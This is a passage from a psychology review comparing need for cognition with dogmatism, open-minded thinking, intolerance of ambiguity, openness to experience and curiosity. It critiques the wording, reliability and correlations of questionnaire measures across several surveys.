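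Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, tested the explanation with 539 American adults. They randomly gave participants either an eight-item scale about changing beliefs or a version that asked about opinions instead. Scores correlated with religious belief at −.42 on the beliefs version and −.20 on the opinions version, which is a shared variance of about 18 percent compared with 4. Participants asked about opinions also scored as more open-minded, with 20 percent at or below the midpoint, compared with 43 percent of those asked about beliefs.

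The correlation with conservative political opinions also weakened, from −.55 to −.36, while the correlations with belief in conspiracies and in the paranormal were slightly stronger with the new wording. We would expect this if the word "belief" makes people think of religion, since the new wording should then matter most for religion and for views that tend to go with it.

The change of one word may not account for the whole difference, because Pennycook and colleagues also replaced "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" with "It is possible for someone to convince me to change my mind", which is easier for a confident person to accept. On a separate question about what kind of God, if any, participants believed in, the correlation with scepticism barely moved, from .30 to .26. People may also really be more willing to change opinions, which include matters of taste, than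 beliefs about facts. In that case the new wording would partly measure a different attitude as well as removing a bias.

The 13-item scale depends heavily on the change of wording, because Stanovich and Toplak classify seven of its items (54 percent) as being about revising what one thinks. That share is well within the range of the short scales that gave the extreme correlations. Stanovich and Toplak expect a correlation with religiosity of around −.20 to −.30 when the scale doesn't use the word "belief".

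The 13-item scale also still correlates with liberal ideology, at .36 in Stanovich and Toplak's *Trust and Contested Beliefs*. PsyPost's *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* describes the sample as 682 American adults recruited online. Liberals in the sample tended to score higher on left-wing authoritarianism, but people who scored high on the 13-item scale tended to score lower on both left-wing authoritarianism (−.20) and right-wing authoritarianism (−.47). So the scale seems to measure something besides political sympathy, although people who dislike authoritarian statements of any kind may simply also like statements that praise open minds.

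### Endorsing a standard and following it

Most items on the 13-item scale are about what people should do. Baron treats the answers as a sign of which standards of good thinking a person endorses, and expects that people may not apply those standards to views they are strongly committed to. Studies in which the scales failed to predict myside bias fit this interpretation. The DOG items are more often about the respondent's own certainty, but the answers still depend on how well respondents know themselves.

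Ruth could sincerely agree that people should always consider evidence against their opinions, because she considers a lot of it before dismissing it. Tom might agree that "Considering too many different opinions often leads to muddled thinking", which lowers his score. Ruth would score as more open-minded than Tom on these two items, even though only Tom changed his mind when he should have.

Measuring prior over-weighting requires knowing how confident a person was beforehand, how strong they took the new evidence to be, and how confident they were afterwards. These questionnaires measure none of the three. Ruth lowered her confidence when she saw the payroll figures, though by much less than she should have, so she could truthfully report that she changes her views in response to evidence. The DOG items come closest, with the claim that no discovery could change the respondent's mind,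 but that describes someone who starts out certain, which is a different fault from giving evidence too little weight.

The scales also can't identify people who update too much. Someone who forms a new view from each newspaper article would agree that people should revise their conclusions in response to new information and deny that any opinion is too important to abandon. They could score almost perfectly on open-mindedness while ignoring everything they had learned before.

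Stanovich and Toplak conclude that to learn how people treat evidence on a disputed issue, researchers have to start from a particular belief, present evidence against it and observe the response. Altemeyer did roughly this in his Bible study, but he recorded only whether students conceded any contradictions, not how much their confidence changed or how much it should have.

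## How far the two traits overlap in surveys

People who enjoy thinking tend to be slightly less dogmatic than people who don't. In recent samples the two traits correlate at about −.15, which is too weak to predict whether someone is dogmatic from their need for cognition. Need for cognition has a similar correlation with need for closure and a stronger one, about .33, with actively open-minded thinking.

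### The correlations

In *The need for cognition*, Cacioppo and Petty reported a weak negative relation between need for cognition and dogmatism among 104 people, and they found it again in their final study. A sample of that size gives only a rough estimate. If the observed correlation were −.25, for example, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −.06 and −.42.

Sternberg, Soleimani Dashtaki and Baydil (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Concept of the Adaptively Intelligent Attitude*, gave the 18-item Need for Cognition Scale and Altemeyer's DOG scale to 187 students at a selective American university. The two scales correlated at −.14, which isn't statistically significant. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −.28 to about zero.

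The 300 adults in *Mind over matter?* answered a different questionnaire, the rationality scale of the Rational-Experiential Inventory, which covers both liking analytic thought and being good at it. Their scores correlated at −.16 with both dogmatism and need for closure. Dogmatism and need for closure correlated at only .22 with each other, although both are supposed to involve a closed mind.

The remaining figures in the table come from the 4-Component Thinking Styles Questionnaire, published in 2023. Its "preference for effortful thinking" scale is a short measure of need for cognition, and its "close-minded thinking" scale measures the tendency to see truth as black and white.

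| Sample | People | Traits compared | r | Shared variance | r corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The need for cognition* | 104 | Need for cognition and dogmatism | weak, negative | small | – |
| Sternberg and colleagues | 183 | Need for cognition and dogmatism | −.14 | 2% | −.17 |
| *Mind over matter?* | 300 | Analytic thinking and dogmatism | −.16 | 3% | −.19 |
| *Mind over matter?* | 300 | Analytic thinking and need for closure | −.16 | 3% | −.18 |
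| Four-component questionnaire, American adults | 399 | Preference for effortful thinking and close-minded thinking | −.25 | 6% | −.29 |
| Four-component questionnaire, American adults | 399 | Preference for effortful thinking and actively open-minded thinking | .33 | 11% | .37 |

Need for cognition and dogmatism correlate at only −.14, so many people can score high on both. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people would be in the top third on both, compared with 11 percent if the traits were unrelated.

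### Could better scales reveal a stronger relation?

The last column of the table estimates how strongly the traits would correlate if both scales were perfectly reliable. The formula is

r between traits = r between scales / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other).

In the student sample, the reliabilities were .76 for need for cognition and .91 for dogmatism. Dividing the observed correlation of −.14 by the square root of their product (.83) corrects it for measurement error and gives −.17, which means the two traits share about 3 percent of their variance.

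So unreliable scales can't be masking a strong relation. For a true correlation of −.50 to show up as −.14, both scales would need reliabilities of about .28, far below any reported value. Chance may also have weakened the result, but even the strongest plausible correlation for these students, −.28, becomes only −.34 after correction for unreliability, which would be about 11 percent of the variance.

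Unreliability lowers observed correlations more when researchers use very short scales. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, reliability was .66 for a ten-item scale of actively open-minded thinking and .77 for a need for cognition scale. A true correlation of .50 between those scales would be observed as about .36.

Students at a selective university may differ less in need for cognition than people in general, which would also weaken the correlation. If their scores were three-quarters as spread out as those of the general population, −.14 would correspond to about −.19 in that population, which is still weak.

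Sternberg and colleagues also measured critical openness, part of a questionnaire on critical thinking. It correlated at .43 with need for cognition and at −.23 with dogmatism. Among students with the same critical openness, the correlation between need for cognition and dogmatism would be only about −.05. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking are a little less dogmatic mainly because they are a little more open-minded. But the overall correlation between the two traits, −.14, is uncertain, which makes it a weak basis for working out how much each cause contributes.

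The same researchers looked for broad dimensions behind all their measures. In one analysis, need for cognition correlated .72 with a dimension that also included wisdom, creativity and critical thinking. Dogmatism correlated only −.19 with that dimension, but .69 with a separate one that included authoritarianism. In two other analyses with different sets of ability tests, dogmatism didn't belong clearly to any dimension. Need for cognition and dogmatism didn't form opposite ends of a single dimension in any of the three analyses.

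### Four thinking styles instead of one

Researchers developing the four-component questionnaire wanted to know whether people differ along a single dimension from intuitive to analytic or in several separate ways. They collected 265 items from 15 existing scales, including scales of need for cognition, need for closure and actively open-minded thinking. They gave 774 people a random selection of the items along with the cognitive reflection test. They kept the 50 items that correlated with the test at .21 or more, then cut these to 24 after five more studies with 1,196 people, leaving six items for each of four styles.

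| Style | What the items concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | Putting evidence before one's beliefs | "Whether something feels true is more important than evidence" (reversed) |
| Close-minded thinking | Seeing truth as black and white | "The truth does not change" |
| Preference for intuitive thinking | Relying on instinct | "I believe in trusting my hunches" |
| Preference for effortful thinking | Enjoying hard thinking and being good at it | "Thinking is not my idea of an enjoyable activity" (reversed) |

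They then tested the questionnaire on 413 American adults recruited online. The comparative fit index measures how well a statistical model fits the answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and should be above about .90. A model with a single factor scored .45, and a model with four correlated factors scored .94.

This is strong evidence against a single line from intuitive to analytic, although the researchers had partly built the result in by choosing items that formed four groups in earlier samples. The four styles may still have something in common, because a model with one broader disposition behind all four fit the data almost identically to the model with four correlated factors.

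Other measures also distinguish enjoying thought from being open-minded. In *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, Dawson, Julku and colleagues (2024) looked for factors in a large set of questionnaires and tests. Curiosity and positive attitudes to science formed one factor, and open-mindedness to new information formed another.

### Which styles go with doubtful beliefs

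The 413 Americans also answered questions about their religious, paranormal and conspiracy beliefs, their happiness and their empathy, and rated how profound random sentences of abstract buzzwords seemed. The developers ran one regression for each outcome, with all four thinking styles as predictors. Each coefficient, β, shows how much the outcome differs, in standard deviations, between people one standard deviation apart on one style but equal on the other three.

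| Outcome | Actively open-minded thinking (β) | Preference for effortful thinking (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.47 | −.05 |
| Conspiracy belief | −.37 | −.08 |
| Finding random buzzwords profound | −.26 | about 0 |
| Paranormal belief | −.25 | −.03 |
| Happiness | −.19 | .38 |
| Empathy | −.07 | .38 |

Open-mindedness predicted all four kinds of belief or judgment at the top of the table, while preference for effortful thinking predicted none of them. The two subscales are almost equally reliable (.89 and .88), so measurement error doesn't explain the difference. The effortful thinking subscale does measure something, because it was the best predictor of happiness and empathy.

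People who preferred effortful thinking believed in fewer conspiracies, with a simple correlation of −.25. The regression coefficient is only about −.08 because it excludes the part of that correlation explained by other thinking styles. About −.12 arises because people who like effort tend to be more open-minded, which predicts less conspiracy belief (.33 × −.37), and about −.05 comes from links with the other two styles.

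The interpretation of the −.12 depends on cause and effect. If years of enjoying hard thinking make people more open-minded, that open-mindedness is an indirect benefit of need for cognition that doesn't show up in the regression. If education or upbringing produces both traits, the open-mindedness isn't a benefit of need for cognition. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

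For their second, much larger study, the developers surveyed 1,090 Americans and 1,001 Canadians in August 2020. People with a stronger preference for effortful thinking held fewer misconceptions about COVID-19, with a correlation of −.41 in both countries. In the regressions, which now also included the cognitive reflection test, the coefficient for this preference was −.10 in the United States and −.17 in Canada, compared with −.39 and −.34 for open-mindedness. Preference for effortful thinking also helped predict how well people told true headlines about vaccines from false ones, with coefficients of about .15, compared with .25 for open-mindedness.

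In the developers' second study, people who liked effortful thinking were somewhat better informed even when the other thinking styles were held constant, although open-mindedness better predicted how well informed people were. The developers' conclusion that a preference for effortful thinking is not characteristic of critical thinking and scepticism is therefore too strong.

### Changing one's position on God

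Someone who doubts a conspiracy theory may never have believed it, so their doubt doesn't show that they ever changed their mind. The developers therefore asked people whether they believed in God, didn't believe, didn't know or took no stance, and then whether they had ever held one of the other positions. In the first study 48 percent had, compared with about 30 percent in the second.

The table shows how the odds of having changed position differ with each extra point on a subscale, when the other styles are equal. The first study also adjusted for the strength of people's religious beliefs. The second adjusted for their country, their score on the cognitive reflection test and their present position on God.

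| Style | First study (413 people) | Second study (2,091 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 39% higher odds | 20% higher odds |
| Close-minded thinking | 27% lower odds | 16% lower odds |
| Preference for effortful thinking | 19% lower odds (not significant) | 1% higher odds (not significant) |

In the larger study, how much people enjoyed hard thinking made essentially no difference to whether they changed their position. In the smaller one, people who enjoyed it were, if anything, less likely to have changed. Scores on the reflection test didn't clearly predict a change either.

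This measure comes closer to capturing belief revision than most questionnaires, because people report something that happened instead of how they think they ought to reason. But they had to recall changes that might be decades old, and nobody asked what had caused them. Someone who left their church after marrying an atheist counts the same as someone who left after studying the history of the Bible. Giving up a religion could also lead people to see themselves as following the evidence, rather than the other way around.

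A change of position does not show good updating either. Among believers, 14 percent reported having changed, compared with 52 percent of others. These data cannot distinguish a person who weighed the arguments carefully and kept the position they grew up with from one who never considered an alternative.

### Problems with the questionnaire

How the developers chose items affects what the subscales measure. They kept an item only if people who gave the analytic answer also tended to do well on the reflection test. That favours items about ability, and three of the six items on preference for effortful thinking are about ability, including "I am not a very analytical thinker". Someone who knows they can reason well might disagree with that statement and still find reasoning tiresome.

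Choosing every item by the same test also makes the subscales correlate with one another. Two subscales that each correlate at .35 with the test, and otherwise have nothing in common, will still correlate at about .12 with each other. The figure of .33 may therefore overstate how closely enjoyment of thinking, as a motive, goes with open-mindedness.

The wording of the items is also a problem, because all six in each subscale are worded in the same direction. Every item on open-mindedness states a closed-minded view, and every item on preference for effortful thinking expresses dislike of thinking or lack of skill at it. People who agree with everything will therefore score low on both, and high on close-minded and intuitive thinking. All six correlations among the four subscales have the sign that such indiscriminate agreement would produce.

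If the habit of agreeing accounted for 10 percent of the variance in each subscale, removing it would lower the correlation between preference for effortful thinking and open-mindedness from .33 to about .26, and weaken the correlation with close-minded thinking from −.25 to about −.17. The second figure is close to the −.14 found with the DOG and Need for Cognition scales, which are both balanced. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the developers did remove some habitual agreers by excluding 59 people who did not strongly disagree that they had been to every country in the world.

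A habit of agreeing doesn't easily explain why open-mindedness predicted beliefs so much better than preference for effortful thinking. That habit should affect both subscales in the same way, because all their items are reversed.

The wording of the open-mindedness items is a more likely source of bias in the results on religion. Five of the six items contain "believe" or "beliefs", a problem that other short scales of open-mindedness share. The developers acknowledge that this wording may have inflated the correlation of −.49 between open-mindedness and religious belief. The wording matters less for the results on conspiracy theories.

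Some items are also doubtful signs of a closed mind. One is that evidence that conflicts with a belief doesn't necessarily make the belief wrong. This is true, but agreeing with it lowers a person's open-mindedness score. Someone who holds a belief at odds of 16 to 1 and meets evidence of 2 to 1 against it should still hold it at 8 to 1. A physicist might agree that the truth does not change while being very unsure what it is, and would score as close-minded without being dogmatic.

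### Tests in other countries

Researchers in Turkey independently tested the questionnaire in 2023, with 695 students in one study and 486 in another, most of them women. They changed "belief" to "opinion" in the translation. Four correlated factors again fitted reasonably well, with indices of .91 and .92, once they allowed for two nearly identical items about the lack of a middle ground between true and false.

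Liking effortful thought and trusting intuition were almost unrelated among the Turkish students, with correlations of .05 and −.15. The students' resistance to change, which the researchers treated as part of political ideology, correlated at −.35 with open-mindedness in the first study but only at −.17 with liking effortful thought.

Preference for effortful thinking was again the weakest predictor overall. After the researchers controlled for the other thinking styles, it did not predict belief in conspiracies in general or about COVID-19. But in the first study open-mindedness didn't predict general conspiracy belief either, so the sharpest contrast in the American data did not fully replicate. Across all the beliefs in that study, the coefficients for open-mindedness were between −.06 and −.19, much smaller than the American ones. The new wording, the country or the use of student participants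 may explain some of the difference.

The second Turkish study also included the full 18-item Need for Cognition Scale. On average, it explained 2 percent of the variance in 18 outcomes, such as moral values and attitudes to vaccines, compared with 9 percent for the four-component questionnaire. Four scores would explain more variance than one by chance alone, but with 486 people, that difference would be less than one percentage point. So the weak results for preference for effortful thinking aren't simply due to its having only six items.

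In *Thinking Styles (And How We Measure Them) Matter*, Ballová Mikušková, Kohút and colleagues (2025) wrote a balanced version of the questionnaire to address its one-directional wording. They tested the questionnaire outside the United States and Canada, in samples of 1,233 and 712 people. A four-factor model fitted acceptably, and both the original and the balanced version predicted unfounded beliefs. The researchers considered both scales good and the balanced one slightly better. A habit of agreeing therefore doesn't seem to explain the separation between the four styles.

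They also found conceptual and statistical problems with the subscales for open- and close-minded thinking, the two closest to dogmatism, so the correlations of .33 and −.25 are less reliable than they look. The evidence that enjoying effort is separate from both kinds of thinking is stronger because it doesn't depend on the exact size of those correlations.

### Groups that might be high in both

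A weak correlation across a whole sample could hide a group of people who love analysis and never change their minds. Researchers can look for such groups with latent profile analysis, which groups people who have similar patterns of scores on several measures. The most direct test would group people by need for cognition and dogmatism, but two studies published in 2026 instead grouped them by what they believed and then compared how the groups liked to think.

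Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, sorted 430 Swedish adults and high-school students into four groups by how much they believed in conspiracies. The researchers measured participants' enjoyment of analytic thought on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave them four reflection problems.

| Conspiracy belief | People | Enjoyment of analytic thought | Self-rated analytic ability | Reflection problems solved (of 4) | Average age |
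|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 164 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 2.6 | 35 |
| Fairly weak | 124 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.4 | 28 |
| Fairly strong | 105 | 3.43 | 3.58 | 2.4 | 27 |
| Strongest | 37 | 3.75 | 3.99 | 2.4 | 39 |

The strongest believers said they enjoyed analytic thought as much as the weakest believers did, and more than the two groups in between. They also rated their analytic ability highest, though not significantly higher than the weakest believers rated theirs. The groups did about equally well on the reflection problems. An ordinary correlation would mostly fail to show this pattern, because the high scores at the two ends have opposite effects on it.

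Karlsson and colleagues suggest that people may come to believe in conspiracies by intuition and then use analysis to defend the belief. If so, the strongest believers would resemble Ruth. The strongest believers also reported relying more on intuition than the weakest did, which fits this explanation. But the researchers didn't measure dogmatism, and believing strongly in conspiracies isn't the same as being unwilling to reconsider them.

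Age may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The two middle groups were younger on average and presumably included more of the high-school students, who may enjoy analysis less than adults do. The strongest group also had only 37 people, so its average could be off by about a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

*Mind over matter?* measured dogmatism and sorted its 300 participants by their belief in science and in the paranormal, which produced two groups. The 165 people who believed more in science and less in the paranormal averaged 77.6 on analytic thinking, compared with 73.5 for the other 135, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The two groups didn't differ significantly in dogmatism or need for closure.

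The researchers' conclusion that rigidity goes with strong convictions of any kind doesn't follow from this result, because two groups can have similar dogmatism scores when neither is very dogmatic. The whole sample averaged 21.5 on a scale from 11 to 55, so most people rejected most of the dogmatic statements. The groups also differed in dogmatism by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which could be a real difference but is hard to detect with 300 people.

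In the same sample, people who believed more strongly in science tended to score higher on both analytic thinking and dogmatism (a correlation of .20 for each), even though those two traits had a slight negative correlation with each other. People who like firm statements may agree more readily with the science questionnaire's items about science being the best route to truth, which may explain part of the correlation with dogmatism. Still, strong believers in science are a plausible group in which to look for people who both enjoy analysis and hold their conclusions too firmly.

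## Intolerance of ambiguity, openness to experience and curiosity

Researchers often use three other traits as substitutes for need for cognition or dogmatism. Intolerance of ambiguity is closer to dogmatism. Openness to experience is too broad to match with either, because one part nearly duplicates need for cognition and another consists largely of political and religious views. Epistemic curiosity, the desire for new knowledge, is close to need for cognition. But some people are curious mainly because not knowing bothers them, which seems closer to need for closure.

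### Intolerance of ambiguity

When Else Frenkel-Brunswik introduced the idea of intolerance of ambiguity in the late 1940s, she was interested in whether people can accept that one person or thing has both good and bad features. *Coping with failures*, a 2025 study of how people react to disappointing results, quotes her definition of it as a tendency to "resort to black and white solutions" and to reach conclusions too early. For example, a child who can't bear mixed feelings about a parent may decide that the parent is perfect. In 1962 Budner narrowed the definition to a tendency to see ambiguous situations as threatening. *Measuring Tolerance for Ambiguity* (Lietz, 2023) explains that Budner meant situations that are new, complex or insoluble.

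One of Frenkel-Brunswik's tests used a series of pictures in which a dog gradually turned into a cat. The longer people kept calling it a dog, the less tolerant of ambiguity she judged them to be. But someone who still sees a dog when the picture is mostly cat is holding on to a first impression against the evidence, which is more like over-weighting a prior than disliking unclear situations.

In *Revised Scale for Ambiguity Tolerance*, MacDonald (1970) made a similar objection and distinguished intolerance of ambiguity from rigidity. Someone with either trait may seize on the first answer they find, but a rigid person keeps it when contrary evidence arrives, while a person who is intolerant of ambiguity may readily replace it with a better one. Tom may be intolerant of ambiguity, but his quick change of mind about antibiotics suggests that he isn't rigid.

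MacDonald thought intolerance of ambiguity and dogmatism often occur together, and a survey of 789 students at Ithaca College supports this. Intolerance of ambiguity correlated at .42 with Rokeach's dogmatism (D) scale and at .41 with a rigidity scale. MacDonald's questionnaire had a reliability of .63. If the D scale's reliability was about .82, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation between intolerance of ambiguity and dogmatism from .42 to about .58.

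Both figures are probably too high. Agreement counts as intolerant on 15 of MacDonald's 20 true-or-false items and as dogmatic on every item of the D scale, so people who tend to agree with statements score higher on both. MacDonald acknowledged the imbalance but did not test its effect. The questionnaires also overlap in content. One of MacDonald's items, "There's a right way and a wrong way to do almost everything", would fit just as well in a dogmatism scale.

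### Scales that hardly hold together

For decades most researchers used Budner's 16-item questionnaire. Its reliability (alpha) averaged only .49 across 13 samples, which implies an average correlation between items of about .06. Some other scales of the time were worse, and MacDonald mentions two with reliabilities of .08 and .16.

Yet people who took Budner's questionnaire twice, two weeks to two months apart, got similar scores, with a correlation of .85. They apparently gave consistent answers to items that had little to do with one another. One item on UBC Sauder's *Intolerance of Ambiguity Scale* page is that experts who can't give a definite answer probably don't know much. Another, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Are you tolerant of change?*, is about wanting to live in a foreign country for a while. A person could easily distrust hesitant experts and also want to live abroad.

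Such a scale may have no general trait to measure. *Tolerance of ambiguity as a content specific construct* concluded that how well people tolerate ambiguity depends on the topic. Ruth enjoys a crossword clue that she can read in two ways, but she may hate a study of tax cuts that finds mixed results.

Later questionnaires are more consistent. Lietz reports a reliability of .83 for McLain's 2009 13-item scale and .73 for a 12-item revision of Budner's scale by Herman and colleagues. *Need for cognitive closure, tolerance for ambiguity, and perfectionism* found a reliability of .68 for a German version of the revision among medical school applicants. The revision includes items on valuing people from different backgrounds, which suit Lietz's research on diversity but make the scale less useful for studying how people think.

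One item on Budner's intolerance of ambiguity scale states that complicated problems are more fun than simple ones, and disagreeing counts as intolerance. The Need for Cognition Scale has a very similar item about preferring complex problems to simple ones. Anyone who enjoys hard thinking will therefore look a little more tolerant of ambiguity, regardless of how they feel about unclear situations.

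If answers to the item correlated at .60 with need for cognition and the other 15 items were unrelated to it, Budner's whole scale would correlate with need for cognition at about −.11. In a scale of the same length whose items correlated at .30 on average, the same item would produce a correlation of only about −.06, because answers to the other items would vary together and account for more of the variance in total scores. A correlation of −.11 is small, but it is nearly as large as the −.14 between need for cognition and dogmatism in Sternberg and colleagues' student sample.

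### Ambiguity and the wish for an answer

Lietz cites a correlation of .48 between intolerance of ambiguity and need for closure. In *Ambiguity and uncertainty tolerance, need for cognition, and their association with stress*, Iannello, Mottini and colleagues (2017) measured both in 212 Italian doctors. Despite the title, they did not measure need for cognition. Doctors who tolerated ambiguity better scored lower on all five parts of the Need for Closure Scale, with correlations from −.25 for decisiveness to −.44 for predictability.

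The correlation with the "discomfort with ambiguity" subscale was only −.37, or about −.51 after correction for unreliability. Judging by their names, the two measures should be near opposites. The tolerance questionnaire had seven items, and the example Iannello and colleagues give is about whether a good task has clear instructions. A doctor could want clear instructions at work without minding uncertainty elsewhere.

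Evidence on how intolerance of ambiguity relates to need for cognition is more indirect. *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 723 people in China, most of them students, and measured a neighbouring trait, intolerance of uncertainty. That trait concerns bad things that might happen, while intolerance of ambiguity concerns unclear situations in the present. Intolerance of uncertainty was almost unrelated to epistemic curiosity (.09), which was strongly related to need for cognition in the same sample. If intolerance of ambiguity behaves similarly, people who hate unclear situations may be about as interested in learning as anyone else.

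Intolerance of ambiguity therefore seems closer to closed-mindedness than to a dislike of thinking. Stanovich and Toplak also say that their group's original idea of actively open-minded thinking included tolerance of ambiguity combined with a willingness to postpone closure. But people who tolerate ambiguity don't necessarily update well, because they can be comfortable leaving a question open after the evidence has settled it.

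### Openness to experience and its facets

Many psychologists divide personality into five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. A widely used questionnaire splits openness into six facets: fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas and values. The ideas facet covers interest in abstract and intellectual questions, and the values facet covers willingness to depart from traditional political, social and religious views.

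Researchers disagree about how many facets openness to experience has. Pearman (2022), in *Examining the Structure of Openness to Experience*, combined items from six questionnaires, gave them to 669 American adults and found ten facets. Need for cognition correlated at .76 with openness as a whole, but its correlations with individual facets ranged from .12 for Unconventionality (breaking with social norms) to .80 for Depth (interest in complex topics such as philosophy and science).

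The figure of .76 depends on which items were used to measure openness. About 40 percent of the items behind Pearman's overall openness score came from a single inventory, much of which is about curiosity, quick understanding and reflection. Scores on that inventory correlated at .96 with openness as a whole, compared with only .69 for a questionnaire with facets for emotions, adventure and political views. A study using only that questionnaire would probably find a weaker relation with need for cognition.

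Colin DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2007 that openness to experience has two main aspects, which they called Intellect (quickness, ingenuity and ideas) and Openness (art, imagination and fantasy). In Pearman's sample the two aspects correlated at .32, so they share about 10 percent of their variance. The table shows how five facets from another questionnaire relate to each aspect.

| Facet | Correlation with Intellect | Correlation with Openness |
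|---|---|---|
| Interest in abstract ideas | .45 | .52 |
| Adventurousness | .35 | .29 |
| Imagination | .26 | .62 |
| Emotionality | −.02 | .42 |
| Liberalism (the values facet) | .00 | .19 |

DeYoung's Intellect aspect differs from need for cognition because it combines two separate things, enjoying deep questions and feeling clever. Some of its items, such as "Am quick to understand things", are about ability. This may be why interest in abstract ideas was slightly more closely related to Openness than to Intellect, although Pearman measured that interest with a single item, so the difference could be noise. When Pearman divided the trait more and more finely, the Depth facet also split off from the cultural half, while confidence in one's own quickness remained in the intellectual half.

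### The politics of the values facet

In Pearman's study, higher scores on the values facet were more liberal, and the facet included an item about tending to vote for liberal candidates. Scores on this facet were unrelated to DeYoung's Intellect aspect and correlated at only .15 with a short measure of intellectual curiosity. An openness score that sums the ideas and values facets therefore combines two nearly unrelated things.

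The values facet is also a poor measure of open-mindedness. Suppose Ruth has a sister who has voted for the left since she was nineteen and has never seriously considered an argument against it. The sister will get a higher openness score than Ruth on the voting item, though both are equally dogmatic. Kashdan, McKnight and Fincham (2011) likewise point out that people can score high on openness because they are imaginative and politically liberal, yet be reluctant to challenge themselves.

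Pearman's results on authoritarianism support this criticism. One of the ten facets, Nonconformity, covers both political attitudes and rejection of traditional ways of life. People who scored high on it tended to score lower on right-wing authoritarianism (−.38) but higher on left-wing authoritarianism (.44), which includes agreeing that the rich should lose their belongings and status. If Nonconformity measured an open mind, both correlations should have been negative. Openness as a whole was not significantly related to either kind of authoritarianism, and Depth had no correlation at all with the left-wing kind.

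Surveys have repeatedly linked openness to politics. *The relationship between Openness to Experience and political ideology* (Van Hiel, Kossowska and Mervielde, 2000) found that more open people held less right-wing views in samples of Belgian adults and students. *Openness as a predictor of political orientation* (Roets, Cornelis and Van Hiel) analysed surveys of more than 175,000 people in up to 26 European countries. More open people leaned to the left in Western Europe, but the pattern was different in Eastern Europe, plausibly because the left was the established order in formerly communist countries. If so, openness goes with doubts about local traditions, and its usual link with the left reflects Western history more than how left-wing people think.

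Openness as a whole has a stronger negative correlation with closed-mindedness than need for cognition seems to have. It correlated at −.40 with need for closure in Pearman's sample, compared with −.16 between analytic thinking and need for closure in *Mind over matter?*. The facet with the strongest correlation (−.55) was one that Pearman called Curiosity, though it mainly covers seeking out new experiences. This is unsurprising, since the Need for Closure Scale asks whether people like order and predictability, and those who seek out new experiences will tend to say no. We can infer little from this correlation about whether they would accept evidence against a belief. Unconventionality had almost no relation to need for closure (.04).

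### Two kinds of curiosity

In 1954 Daniel Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, which is about sights, sounds and other sensations, from epistemic curiosity, which is about knowledge. Jordan Litman later divided epistemic curiosity into interest curiosity, which comes from the pleasure of finding things out, and deprivation curiosity, which comes from the discomfort of lacking a particular piece of knowledge and ends when the person gets it. Ruth shows interest curiosity when she picks up a book about taxes in Byzantium because it looks fun, and deprivation curiosity when she lies awake because she can't solve the last clue in her crossword.

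*The association between personal interest and critical thinking*, a 2026 paper, describes Litman's Epistemic Curiosity Scale, which measures interest-type and deprivation-type curiosity with five items each. People rate each item from 1 to 4, and the original reliabilities were .79 for interest and .84 for deprivation. In *Validity of the Interest-and Deprivation-Type Epistemic Curiosity Model in Germany*, Litman and Mussel (2013) compared several statistical models in samples of 395 and 191 people, and the model with two types fitted best. In these two samples and a third sample of 249 people, those who scored high on either type also tended to score high on measures of intellectual stimulation.

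Tian and colleagues found a correlation of .51 between the two types, or about .63 after correction for unreliability. That is too low for them to be one trait but high enough that most people with a lot of one will have a fair amount of the other. Tian and colleagues first had to drop two items to get a good fit, one about enjoying discussions of abstract concepts and one about conceptual problems keeping the respondent awake. Litman had assigned the first to interest and the second to deprivation, but each also seemed to belong with the other type. These two items sound the most like need for cognition, which suggests a person may enjoy hard thinking for either reason.

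### Deprivation curiosity and need for closure

Deprivation curiosity resembles need for closure because in both, not knowing feels unpleasant and an answer brings relief. It is even closer to what Cohen and colleagues called need for cognition in 1955, a tension that lasts until a situation makes sense. The 2025 paper *The Impact of Epistemic Curiosity on Traffic Risky Behavior* reports a further similarity from earlier research. People high in deprivation curiosity tend to be cautious and to conform to popular attitudes, while people high in interest curiosity do not.

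Any definite answer can satisfy a need for closure, but deprivation curiosity is a desire for the specific answer that is missing. Someone trying to remember an actor's name, for example, gets no relief when a friend confidently suggests the wrong one. A strong need for closure therefore leads people to stop searching early, while deprivation curiosity may keep them working on a problem long after others have given up.

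The survey results also separate need for closure from deprivation curiosity. People high in need for closure tend to be low in openness, but people high in deprivation curiosity tend to be high in interest curiosity and to like intellectual stimulation. Tian and colleagues also used a second questionnaire with its own measure of deprivation. People who scored higher on it, meaning that gaps in their knowledge bothered them more, tended to enjoy exploration considerably more (a correlation of .42) and to be only slightly less able to cope with the stress of new situations (−.13).

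Tian and colleagues report the tiny correlation (.09) between intolerance of uncertainty and epistemic curiosity only for the whole curiosity scale, so the correlations for deprivation and interest curiosity could differ. For instance, a correlation of .25 for deprivation and −.09 for interest would produce the same .09 overall. Deprivation curiosity could therefore still be moderately linked to dislike of uncertainty.

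Wanting only to fill a gap in one's knowledge resembles need for closure, and this similarity may matter most once the person has an answer. They then have no further motive to check whether it is true, whereas someone who reads for enjoyment has a reason to keep reading.

### Different names for the same trait

Maynard Goff and Phillip Ackerman introduced typical intellectual engagement in 1992 to measure how people normally use their minds, whereas intelligence tests measure the best people can do. Woo, Harms and Kuncel (2007), in *Integrating personality and intelligence*, found that it correlated with need for cognition nearly as highly as the reliabilities of the two scales allow. The scales also correlated similarly with other measures. Woo and colleagues concluded that the two scales may measure the same trait.

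The scales correlate partly because they share items. Pearman's example of an item on typical intellectual engagement, "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve", appears almost word for word in the Need for Cognition Scale, as does a statement that thinking is not the respondent's idea of fun. This overlap also makes it harder to argue that the scales measure different things.

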